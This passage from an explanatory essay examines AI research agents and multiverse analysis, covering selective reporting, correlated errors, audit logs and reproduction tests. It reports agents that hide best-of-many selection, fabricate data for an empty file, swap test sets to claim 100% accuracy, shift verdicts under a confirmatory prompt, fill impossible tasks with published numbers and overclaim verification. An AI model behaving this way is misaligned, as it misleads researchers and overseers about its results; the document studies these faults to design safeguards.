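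### What mixing can repair

Adding a different model helps more than adding copies of the same one. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a model family and 0.2 between families. Then 150 agents from one family are equivalent to 2.0 independent analysts, 75 from each of two families to 2.8, and 30 from each of five to 3.8. With these correlations, the number cannot exceed five (1/0.2), however many agents and families a researcher adds.

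Models from different companies can have the same analytic habits. In the SPY study, mixing Sonnet and Opus meant that a substantial share of the agents used each of the two measures of market efficiency. But mixing models would not have brought back the relative changes that most human teams used, because both the Claude agents and GPT-5.2 avoided them. In the immigration study, the median similarity between a Claude Code specification and a Codex specification was 0.55, higher than the 0.45 between two Claude Code specifications. When the task called for combining several survey questions into one scale, both agents' estimates differed from the human ones in the same direction.

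Personas are less reliable. Alizadeh and colleagues gave two agents, Claude Code and Codex, a persona that believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Both agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates hardly moved. The changes did not resemble the differences between anti-immigration and neutral human teams. Across eight choices that earlier research had linked to the teams' views, the correlation with the human pattern was −0.27 for Claude Code and 0.31 for Codex, neither clearly different from zero. Miao and colleagues had found a large effect from personas using an older model and ten rounds of analysis.

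When a persona does change the results, as in the runs that searched for support, the change reflects the instructions in the prompt. An organiser could instead assign methods directly, for example by telling a third of the agents to use relative changes. This would add the missing specifications to the multiverse, but the agents' use of that method would not be evidence that they consider it reasonable.

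Giving agents different background information might make them more independent, provided that they don't read each other's conclusions. For example, one agent could get the survey's technical documentation and another a review of the statistical literature. The studies above did not try this. Some errors would remain, because every agent would still have the same dataset and none could control for a variable missing from it.

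### Experiments on the analyst

With agents, researchers can also vary the analyst and hold everything else fixed. Bertran and colleagues assigned every persona to every model and gave them identical data, so they could attribute differences in the results to the persona or the model. Researchers can't assign political beliefs or 20 years of statistical training to a human team. Gao and Xiao could likewise measure the effect of reviews before any agent saw the top-rated reports.

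An experimenter can also control what the analyst knows. In a second experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published paper on immigration. They tested five levels of information, with ten new runs per agent at each level. Given only a description of the methods, Claude Code matched the sign and significance of 69% of the coefficients and Codex matched 78%, but both almost never matched the exact numbers. With the original code, both reproduced the results almost perfectly.

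The failures exposed four decisions that the paper and its supplement had left out. One was how to treat the code 999,996, which marked people who had not stated their household income. Making these decisions differently changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents. A human analyst who has seen the paper's analysis code can't go back to working from the methods section alone, but a new run of the agent starts with no memory of that code.

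In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao also argue that agents lack the personal histories of human researchers, so any disagreement that remains must come from the research question. This goes too far. Models learn their methods from human writing, and copies of a model differ partly because the software picks each word at random from the likely options. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Gao and Xiao set it to 1.0, as did Bertran and colleagues, who chose that value so that chance would add to the variety of analyses. A lower setting would probably have produced less disagreement about the same questions.

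A report that cites agreement among agents should therefore give the number of runs for each model, the temperature and the prompts, and say whether the agents could see each other's work. It should show the results separately for each model. In the volume example, an average over all 185 agents would hide the fact that Codex almost always counted shares while the Claude agents were split.

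## Selective reporting that a complete multiverse cannot show

Running more agents adds specifications to a report, but even a complete report can present a selected result. Spector writes in *Multiverse Analysis Can Increase Research Integrity* that the method gives "total transparency", because a researcher who needs 40 attempts to find significance has to mention all 40. That is true of attempts inside the declared set. But even if an agent truthfully reports every specification in that set, the agent or its user can still select elsewhere.

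| What someone selects | Why readers can't see it in the table of specifications | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The question, dataset, measures or sample size | Every specification uses the same ones | Registration before data collection, or new data |
| Which projects to publish | Each project has its own table | A register of all projects, or replication |
| Which specifications belong to the set | A deleted option leaves no row | A list fixed before the results |
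| A leaky test, an easy benchmark or invented data | Every row has the same fault | Fresh data, logs and code |
| The verdict | The table contains estimates, not conclusions | A verdict rule fixed in advance, which a script applies |

### Choices made before the analysis

A multiverse covers one question and one dataset, so every row shares the choices the researcher made before listing the forks. The dispute over teenagers and technology shows how much the question can matter. Rohrer and colleagues recount that Twenge and her co-authors disagreed with some of the decisions behind Orben and Przybylski's specification curve, which had shown a small association. They ran their own on the same three datasets and found a substantial negative association for girls who use social media. We have no reason to think either team chose its question by looking at the results. But an agent could produce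 both curves, and its user could submit only the more convenient one, with every row correct.

Measures can go unreported in the same way. A researcher might give participants four questionnaires on well-being and give the agent the data from only one. The agent could not use the other three in any specification, and its report would not mention them.

Researchers can also choose when to stop collecting data. If a treatment has no effect and an experimenter tests for one at five evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14% instead of 5%. Every specification uses a sample that was cut off when the result looked favourable, so many of them are likely to look favourable together. A joint test doesn't correct for this, because it shuffles the final dataset and treats its size as fixed. A machine learning agent makes the same mistake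 if it keeps adding seeds until the new method is ahead.

Registering the sample size in advance would expose this. Researchers who want to look at the results early can use a stricter threshold. Requiring p < 0.016 at each of five looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at about 5%. To check how the question and the measures were chosen, a journal can ask for the full questionnaire and a plan dated before data collection. Registration is less convincing for a public dataset that the agent could have explored beforehand, so a new sample is the better check in that case.

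### Projects that nobody publishes

A valid joint test gives a false positive in 5% of projects where no effect exists. Someone who runs 20 such projects has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one false positive. They can publish that project with its complete multiverse and drop the other 19. Rohrer and colleagues suggest that authors who use a multiverse to persuade may leave it out when it does not support their conclusion.

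Agents make the strategy affordable. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an automated system called FARS completed 100 papers in 228 hours, at an average cost of $1,040 each. The table below uses that price and assumes that the projects are independent and that none of the effects is real. The last column shows the chance that a project passes its joint test and then passes again on fresh data.

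| Projects run | Cost | At least one passes | At least one passes twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,040 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 5 | $5,200 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 20 | $20,800 | 64% | 4.9% |
| 60 | $62,400 | 95% | 14% |
| 100 | $104,000 | 99.4% | 22% |

Replication helps a great deal, but someone with a large enough budget can still get past a single replication.

If all 20 projects tested the same claim on different datasets, the 19 dropped failures are direct evidence against it. If they tested 20 unrelated claims, the failures are weak evidence about the published one, but they show how many chances the operator had to find a positive result. For example, suppose an operator tests 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, using a joint test that detects 80% of real effects and has a 5% false positive rate. The operator will publish about eight true findings and 4.5 false ones, so 36% of the published claims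 will be false even though each paper reports its own multiverse in full.

A public register would help if operators had to enter each project before its first analysis. A reader could then see, for example, that an operator registered 20 projects and published one paper. Journals can also accept a study based on its plan, before anyone has results, which removes the reason to drop a null result. Neither safeguard catches an operator who registers nothing until a private run succeeds. Only someone who can count the runs, such as the company that hosts the agent, could find the unregistered projects.

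### Redrawing the set after seeing the results

An agent can also run a full multiverse, look at the results, and then decide which specifications count as the full multiverse. Suppose 40 of 100 specifications support a claim, and one fork has two options with 50 specifications each.

| Option | Specifications | Supporting the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| B | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Both | 100 | 40 (40%) |

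If the agent drops option B, support rises from 40% to 70%. The original table would have shown that the claim depends almost entirely on the choice between A and B, but readers can't see this in the new table because every specification uses option A. A joint test on the remaining 50 specifications is also too lenient. If the two halves gave unrelated results when no effect existed, choosing the better half would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.75%. The real increase would usually be smaller because the halves share data.

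The agent will probably have a reason for dropping option B, since researchers often disagree about which alternatives are equivalent. Rohrer and colleagues warn that without preregistration, researchers may judge alternatives equivalent based on whether they support the result. A reviewer who reads only the reason can't tell whether the agent came up with it before or after seeing the estimates.

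Padding has a similar effect without removing any specifications. If the agent splits option A into three nearly identical versions, the set has 150 specifications with A (105 of which support the claim) and the same 50 with B. Support rises to 110 out of 200, or 55%. Five versions would raise it to 60%, and no number of versions could raise it above 70%.

Padding can happen without any wish to mislead. In the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues, 35% of Claude Code's models had an exact duplicate among its other models. Most of the agents' duplicates came from repeated robustness checks on one preferred specification. Claude Code also exceeded its own plan in every run, fitting about 2.6 times as many models as planned on average. Human teams fitted 1.8 times as many as planned, so exceeding the plan isn't unique to agents. A registered list of models is therefore useful only if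 someone compares it with the final list.

Each result in a set can also be the best of several attempts. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from InnovationEval, a study by Epoch AI. Agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. Once the evaluators removed selection that went beyond the task's scope, little of the claimed improvement remained. A table with one row per dataset would have accurately reported the submitted runs, but every score would have overstated what the method achieves because it came from the best of several noisy runs.

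The remedy is to fix the list of specifications before seeing any results, though researchers often think of a good alternative late. Nettle, in *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, recommends preregistering the alternative specifications and still allows later ones if the author labels them as additions. Deletions need to be labelled too. A reader could then calculate the support in both the registered set (40%) and the revised one (70%) and judge the reason for the change.

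### Faults that every branch shares

An unrecorded confounder can bias all the specifications in the same direction, and agents can introduce shared faults too. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that carry out whole machine learning projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. To rule out memorised answers, they invented a task in which a model must work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

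Luo and colleagues first offered the systems 20 benchmarks of increasing difficulty and asked them to choose four. The benchmarks had meaningless names, but the systems could see the best previous score on each, which was higher for the easier ones. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty tiers. When the researchers removed the scores, the share was 18%, close to the 20% expected by chance. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy benchmarks, but in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it picked the first four on the list, whatever order the benchmarks were in.

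An agent could choose four easy benchmarks, vary the model, seed and metric on each, and report every combination. The new method would look reliable throughout, and readers would learn nothing about harder problems. To prevent this, someone other than the agent can choose the benchmarks or draw them at random from a list that covers the full range of difficulty.

Luo and colleagues also looked for leaked test data. They randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a legitimate method could hardly score above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data, but three of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported 100% accuracy and another reported 97%. In those runs, the system had replaced the dataset with a subset or with data it had generated, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose this.

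In a further experiment, Luo and colleagues found that both systems used test scores to decide which results to pursue or report. They gave each system five candidate projects that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, and then reversed the test scores. The candidate with the worst training and validation scores now had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked it in 49% of trials, compared with none before the reversal, and Agent Laboratory picked it in 10%, compared with 1%. If an agent uses test scores to select the model in every branch, all the reported scores are too high. Withholding the test data until the agent has finished choosing would prevent this.

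These systems used older models, and newer agents seem better at avoiding the textbook mistakes. Yang and colleagues gave seven models 33 tasks in which the only honest response was to report that the task could not be completed as set. They found no cases of peeking at test data or reporting only favourable metrics, and only one inappropriate choice of benchmark in 21 runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined an AI judge's assessments of 135 papers by nine recent agents and found that the judge almost never reported leaked test data. The judge may have missed some cases, but its assessments are consistent with Yang and colleagues' findings.

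Missing data caused far more trouble. When Yang and colleagues supplied a data file with column headings and no rows, all seven models generated data to fill it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows of sensor readings, described four machines that did not exist, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. Removing the pressure to finish from the prompt reduced undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models generated data just as often. These tasks were traps, so we can't infer from these rates how often agents invent data in ordinary work. A multiverse would not protect against this kind of fabrication, because an agent could run 1,000 specifications on the invented readings and report each estimate correctly.

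New data can expose several of these faults at once. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents improved a program using one year's data, and their gains shrank by two thirds on data from a later year. Real differences between the years could explain part of that drop. In the same experiments, the highest scores came disproportionately from runs that broke the rules. An agent that keeps its best-scoring pipeline will therefore tend to keep a faulty one, which makes shared faults more likely to reach the reader, so the pipelines have to be audited before they are ranked.

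Logs and code also help. Luo and colleagues asked an AI reviewer to detect four kinds of fault, some of which they had planted. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. But it raised a false alarm for 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a fault, 100 projects would produce about eight correct warnings and 27 false ones, so a person would have to check each warning. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes scientists using audit agents to prevent test leakage and detect forbidden downloads, but only five of nine auditors noticed an altered error rate when the correct value was buried in a notebook's output.

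Fa and Culjak propose that authors submit their best attempt to refute their own claim, along with a package that reviewers can run. Reviewers would use an agent to search for faults in the result. The agent could try a harder benchmark or look for overlap between training and test data, but it could not recover a questionnaire that the author never shared.

### From estimates to a verdict

Even with a fair set of specifications and sound data, someone has to draw a conclusion from the estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether a prompt could change this step. They repeated the 20 Claude Code and 20 Codex immigration runs with a confirmatory prompt, which told the agents to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

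| | Default prompt | Confirmatory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: significant negative estimates | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: runs concluding "support" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: significant negative estimates | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Codex: runs concluding "support" | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Negative estimates favour the hypothesis. Claude Code produced somewhat more of them under the confirmatory prompt, but the confidence intervals overlap, and a rise of seven percentage points can't account for 16 additional verdicts of "support". A reader who saw only the specification curves would think the prompt made little difference.

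The agents could do this because Alizadeh and colleagues' instructions did not tie the verdict to the estimates. The instructions asked for a plan covering the sample, measures, models and sensitivity checks, and then for a verdict of "support", "lack of support" or "not testable", but not for a rule for choosing the verdict. Suppose a run produces 50 estimates, of which 13 are negative and significant, two are positive and significant, and the rest are inconclusive. Without a rule, the agent can point to the 13 and conclude "support", even though the verdict may well be "lack of support" under a rule that requires significant negative effects on at least four of the six policy questions.

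Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts to the omission of such a rule. Eleven of the 20 default plans contained an explicit rule, compared with eight under the confirmatory prompt. But the paper's counts, broken down by whether the plan had a rule, do not fit that explanation well.

| Claude Code's plan | "Support" with default prompt | "Support" with confirmatory prompt |
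|---|---|---|
| States a verdict rule | 0 of 11 | 6 to 8 of 8 |
| States no verdict rule | 2 of 9 | 10 to 12 of 12 |

Verdicts of "support" became much more common in both rows. If the prompt had only raised the number of plans without a rule from nine to 12, and those plans had still led to "support" 2/9 of the time, we would expect fewer than three such verdicts in total, but there were 18.

A better explanation is that the agent stopped applying strict rules, whether or not its plan contained one. Ten of the 20 default conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, but only two of the confirmatory ones did. The number of runs with a rule requiring a certain number of significant results also fell from six to two. In one run, Claude Code introduced a new rule after seeing the results and concluded "support" because 16 of 18 main estimates had the predicted sign. Those estimates came from overlapping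 data, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. In another run, the agent relied on a looser count instead of the test its plan had named as primary, which was not significant.

An agent can lack an explicit verdict rule and still resist the prompt, as Codex did. None of its default plans and only three of its confirmatory plans contained such a rule, yet it concluded "support" in just five confirmatory runs. Codex never relaxed its significance threshold, but the number of runs that would accept a significant effect of either the stock or the flow of immigrants rose from one to five, which gave the hypothesis two chances to succeed. We can't tell from the experiment why Codex complied less, because the two agents differ in their models, software and preferred analyses. Codex's share of significant positive estimates, which count against the hypothesis, also fell from 15.8%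 to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction did not steer its specifications, but a steered agent would also produce fewer unfavourable estimates.

Conclusions can depart from estimates even without a slanted prompt. Among the 73 human teams that studied the same question, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions. Agents also misread their own machine learning experiments. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logs from agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Of the results that the agents interpreted as improvements, only 16% had beaten the best result so far, but later experiments built on 91%.

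If the rule were fixed in advance and a script applied it and printed the answer, that would close the gap between the table and the verdict. The agent could still write a misleading discussion, but anyone could compare it with the printed verdict. Putting a rule in the plan is not enough, as Claude Code's eight confirmatory runs with a rule show.

The organiser or journal should also write the rule, because a sycophantic agent can register a lenient one. Even under a strict rule, the result depends on which specifications are included. If the rule requires a majority of specifications to support the claim, the claim in the earlier example fails with 40% support but passes with 70% once option B is removed. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test a rule imposed from outside. A useful next experiment would repeat the confirmatory prompt with the rule and the list of specifications already fixed,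 to test whether the agents then try to change the data, the code or the wording of the conclusion.

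## Checking that the reported multiverse matches the analyses run

A script that applies a verdict rule still depends on the table of specifications. Readers need to know two things about that table:

- **Correctness:** each reported result comes from the analysis described in its row.
- **Completeness:** the agent left out no analysis that it ran.

If an agent runs 300 specifications and accurately reports only 192 of them, rerunning those 192 can confirm the reported results but won't reveal the other 108.

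### Rerunning a random sample

A checker rarely needs to rerun every row. If a share f of the rows is false and the checker reruns n rows chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false row is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the rows are false, a checker who tests 59 rows at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If only 1% are false, the checker needs to test 299. These numbers assume a very large table. Smaller tables need slightly fewer checks, so 49 are enough for a table of 192 rows with ten false ones.

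Random checks are good at finding widespread errors but can easily miss a single one. If the headline result is the only false row out of 192, a sample of 59 will include it 31% of the time, so the checker should always rerun the headline result as well. The checker should also draw the sample after the agent submits the table, as the editor does in the commitment model.

At one second per regression, 59 checks take about a minute. In machine learning, the same number of checks would cost about $94 with the one-hour training runs priced earlier and $4,300 with the GPT-2-grade model. A retrained model may not reproduce its score exactly, so the checker needs to decide beforehand how large a difference to accept.

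### Real numbers from the wrong run

Even if the table is right, the paper's text can misreport it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 AI-written papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only searched the files for the reported value would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

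Other numbers have no source. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that removed half the connections in a small neural network and reported that the network now used about 596 picojoules. The agent's results file gave 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after the change. The agent had halved that figure when writing its report, assuming that the hardware would skip the missing connections.

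Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the words around a number with the labels on matching results in the files. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it certified only 23% of all the claims. Most of the uncertified claims were also traceable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence correctly accepted more of the traceable claims, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

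AI auditors also disagree about whole papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge grade 30 of the submissions, it passed twice as many as the official judge. If a journal used a single AI auditor, as Bertran and colleagues did, its results would depend partly on how strict that auditor was.

An agent's claim to have checked its own work is even weaker evidence. In a transcript from *Into the Unknown* (2026), the benchmark that supplied these papers, an agent listed the files in its folder and then said the paper was "manually re-verified". The benchmark calls this "lenient self-verification".

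A script that writes every number into both the table and the text would prevent most misattribution. The research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) must supply a single program that regenerates all its reported numbers, tables and figures without calling an AI model.

### How well agents reproduce published findings

Journals will probably want agents to do the rerunning. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks, using the data and code of 54 papers. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% right. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% right, and often failed because of missing software packages or file paths that worked only on the original authors' computers. Apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, the researchers used only results that had come out the same in three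 manual runs, so faulty original code doesn't explain the errors.

If an agent with a 93.4% success rate reran 59 correct rows, it would fail to match about four of them. A person should therefore investigate each mismatch before anyone accuses an author.

In the ten impossible tasks, the data or code was missing, and the right answer was to say so. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the tasks with the published paper included, and then with the paper and a confirmatory prompt. This prompt was like the one that changed Claude Code's verdicts on immigration, but it asked for the results closest to the published ones.

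| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, paper and confirmatory prompt | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

The confirmatory prompt did not lower overall accuracy, and Codex gave up much less often with it. But on the impossible tasks, the agents filled the gaps with numbers from the paper. The prompt seems to have caused most of this for Codex, but Claude Code did it just as much when given the paper without the prompt. These results are rough because they come from ten tasks with three runs each.

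An agent that checks a multiverse should therefore produce its own results before it sees the reported ones. It may also be better not to tell it which paper it is checking. On another benchmark, both agents scored 100% when they could see titles and authors, but 88.9% and 76.5% when the researchers removed them.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task. Agents received the data and a description of the methods from 48 papers that people had already reproduced, but not the code or results. Depending on the agent, 75% to 91% of the coefficients had the right sign, while always guessing a positive sign would have been right 68% of the time. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients were within 1.96 original standard errors of the original coefficients. Both of these agent results exclude coefficients that the agents failed to produce.

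A failed reproduction is hard to interpret when it was done without the original code. When two of the agents repeated 20 of the papers, 25% to 32% of their coefficients differed between runs by more than 1.96 standard errors. The largest source of discrepancies was missing detail in the papers. One paper didn't specify which number in the data stood for Democrats, so one agent guessed 100 and another correctly guessed 200. The ranking of causes is tentative because an AI model assigned them, and human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 they checked.

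### Silent decisions

The number that stood for Democrats is an example of a silent decision, which is one that appears in the code but not in the write-up. ForkSCOPE, the system by Balaji and colleagues, looks for such decisions in four steps:

1. A language model divides each script into lines that carry out an analytic decision and lines that don't.
2. It divides the write-up into separate claims.
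3. It links each decision to the claims that describe it. A decision with no claim is silent, and one that the claim describes differently is a misalignment.
4. It merges decisions that do the same thing and groups rival options into forks. Two options are rivals if one competent analyst could not use both in the same script.

Suppose a script drops every player without a skin-tone rating, but the report describes only the regression. Readers would assume the analysis covered all the players, but ForkSCOPE would flag the deletion as silent. In the red-card data, the treatment of missing ratings was one of the forks that best predicted whether the hypothesis was declared supported.

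Balaji and colleagues ran ForkSCOPE on 204 of the AI analyses by Bertran and colleagues and 19 analyses by human teams, all addressing the red-card question. From the prose alone, it recovered about 64% of the decisions in the AI code and 53% in the human code. The prose omitted only 7% to 9% of decisions, so it presumably mentioned many of the unrecovered ones too vaguely to identify. When the prose mentioned a decision, it matched the code 92% of the time for AI analyses and 85% for human ones.

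The share of silent decisions depends heavily on which model does the reading. When Balaji and colleagues switched from Claude Opus to Claude Sonnet, the share roughly doubled, and they don't yet know which figure is closer to the truth. A flagged decision is therefore a reason to check the code, but it doesn't prove an omission. The whole exercise cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis, which would be a small expense for a multiverse because one script can produce hundreds of specifications.

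### The search log

ForkSCOPE can only read scripts that someone has kept. To check completeness, a reader needs a search log of everything the agent ran.

An agent's own account can't replace a check of the analyses it ran. Across 5,115 sessions, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports mentioned only 9.4% of their actions. Some omission is inevitable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, agents either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap in 59% to 96% of their reports on those runs.

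Software outside the agent's control should therefore write the log. A reliable log needs three features:

- **Fixed data access.** The agent can analyse the data only through a program that records each run.
- **Append-only entries.** The program adds an entry for every run, including failed ones, and never changes or deletes an old entry.
- **A hash chain.** A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the contents of a file or entry. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous one, so changing an early entry changes all the later fingerprints.

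The example below uses three specifications from the tutoring programme and a toy rule instead of a real hash. The rule produces each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by three, adding the p-value in hundredths and keeping the last two digits. The journal supplies the starting number, 17.

| Entry | Specification | p-value | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National exam, all pupils | 0.23 | 3 × 17 + 23 = 74 | 74 |
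| 2 | School test, all pupils | 0.08 | 3 × 74 + 8 = 230 | 30 |
| 3 | School test, without pupils missing an earlier score | 0.04 | 3 × 30 + 4 = 94 | 94 |

The program sends the last fingerprint, 94, to the journal. Suppose the exam result later disappears from the log. The two remaining entries now give 3 × 17 + 8 = 59 and 3 × 59 + 4 = 181, so the last fingerprint is 81, which the journal can see doesn't match 94.

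The check requires the journal to have its own copy of the fingerprint. Without that copy, a reader could confirm that the log was consistent but not that it was the original. Different logs would often share a two-digit fingerprint by coincidence, but with a standard hash such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find a different log with the same fingerprint.

*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a working open-source research assistant that keeps a hash-chained notebook, logs every action and fingerprints its files. It runs on the user's own computer, so outside readers still need someone other than the user to keep a copy of these records. In *Hearsay* (2026), a study of agents' records, comparison with a separate copy exposed all 115 altered records, a result the design guarantees.

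A hash chain also preserves any false entry that the software wrote. In 11 of the *Hearsay* runs, the software around the agent recorded a failed test as passed. A second check, based on the system's own trace of what had run, flagged all 11 and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) also warns that a recorded workflow may not be the one that ran.

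### An auditable search in economics

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, used a log together with a limited search and a final test on later data. The agent had to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth into one. A simple average of such forecasts is known to be hard to beat.

Shin set up the search with four files: written instructions, a script the agent could edit, an evaluator it was not allowed to change, and a log. The agent kept a change only if the score improved, as in autoresearch, on which Shin based the loop. The agent logged every attempt, and each search had a budget of about 200 experiments. The evaluator scored forecasts for 2000 to 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, then used them to test the final scripts.

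| Search | Experiments | Error relative to the simple average, 2000–2016 | Error relative to the simple average, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three scripts beat the simple average in the search period. On the later data, Runs 1 and 2 beat it by a smaller margin, and Run 3 did worse than it. Runs 1 and 2 still beat the best methods from the original study, which scored 0.974. With only 36 quarters of later data, neither improvement over the simple average was statistically significant.

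The log also shows how the searches drifted. The agent's instructions were to tune one method and not to combine it with others, but in Run 2 it replaced most of that method with a ranking of the forecasters. A reader who saw only the final script would not know when this happened or what the agent had tried first.

Shin's log has weaknesses as evidence of completeness. The agent wrote the entries itself, and all three runs exceeded the budget. The public archive contains the logs and final code but not the full history of the scripts, so outsiders can't rerun most of the 661 experiments. Shin also acknowledges that the model may have learned about the later period during training, which would make the final test too easy.

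### Runs outside the log

A log cannot prove that no analyses ran elsewhere. If a dataset is public, as the red-card and immigration data are, anyone can analyse a copy on another computer. Other records and restrictions can reduce this problem.

Compute accounting compares the log with the computing time that a provider billed. If a log lists 200 one-hour training runs but the bill is for 1,000 hours, the author must explain the other 800. This works for expensive training but not for regressions, since a laptop can run 1,000 of them in about 17 minutes. It also covers only the accounts that the author discloses.

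*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) presents a working tool called K-Veritas. A researcher puts a short command in front of the one that runs the experiment, and the tool records the code, printed results and hardware activity. It sends a fingerprint of this record to an outside service, which signs it with a key the researcher never holds. The service also registers every run under the tool, including failed and interrupted ones, so the final report gives the number of runs and how many the researcher kept.

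The public registry had 43 records when Keita and Homan wrote. One, for a small language model that trained for 2 hours and 23 minutes, shows a single run and clear signs of heavy computation. Another covers an evaluation that took 1.8 seconds, which was too short for the tool to judge the hardware activity. Most regressions would also be too short. Keita and Homan compare the extra work to adding a logging library, but they report no measurements of it, and they are describing their own product.

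K-Veritas cannot count runs outside the tool, and it relies on the computer's operating system to report activity accurately. Keita and Homan plan to add trusted hardware, meaning a processor that can certify what it ran. This would strengthen the evidence that a reported run was genuine but wouldn't rule out other runs on other machines.

For completeness, the strongest option is to keep the data where every analysis has to pass through the log. Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues (2019), in *STAR*, compared several ways to do this:

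- A trusted host runs the tests and returns only the results, but everyone has to trust the host.
- A secure processor does the same in protected memory, but everyone has to trust the processor and the machine it runs in.
- Several institutions each hold part of the data and calculate the results together, which is slow for complicated analyses.
- Researchers run tests on encrypted data, and several institutions have to cooperate to decrypt each result, which they also enter in a public log.

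Servan-Schreiber and colleagues built the last of these. Anyone can verify a result from public information without seeing the data, but the system assumes that the data's owner doesn't help the researchers and that most of the institutions keep the log honestly. Their prototype handles four standard tests, including the t-test and simple correlation. A typical multiverse would need much more, so a trusted host is more practical for now.

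Hosted access can also work for part of a dataset. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that the owner of a medical dataset with about 40,000 patients could release 30,000 records for exploration and withhold 10,000. An agent could explore the released records freely, fix its list of specifications and then run them on the withheld records through the host. The log would cover every analysis of the withheld records, even if the earlier exploration was not logged. Estimates would be less precise, with standard errors about twice as large as those from the full dataset, because they would use only a quarter of the data.

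### Who should hold the log

The author should not hold the only copy of the record. Keita and Homan want an independent non-profit to run the signing service, and eventually several services, so that no single service decides which results count as legitimate. They also want reviewers to treat a signed record as information rather than a verdict. A stolen signing key would let someone certify false records, so the service also needs outside audits.

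A data archive is well placed to keep the log for data it hosts, because it already controls access. For other data, a journal could store the fingerprints at little cost and without seeing anything confidential, but the author would have to hand over the full log for review. The company that hosts the agent could also count unpublished projects, but it has a conflict of interest when a paper evaluates the company's own model.

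The report should state what the log covers, regardless of who holds it. A host can confirm that a log covers "all analyses of the 10,000 withheld records". For a public dataset, no one can confirm more than "all analyses run under this tool".
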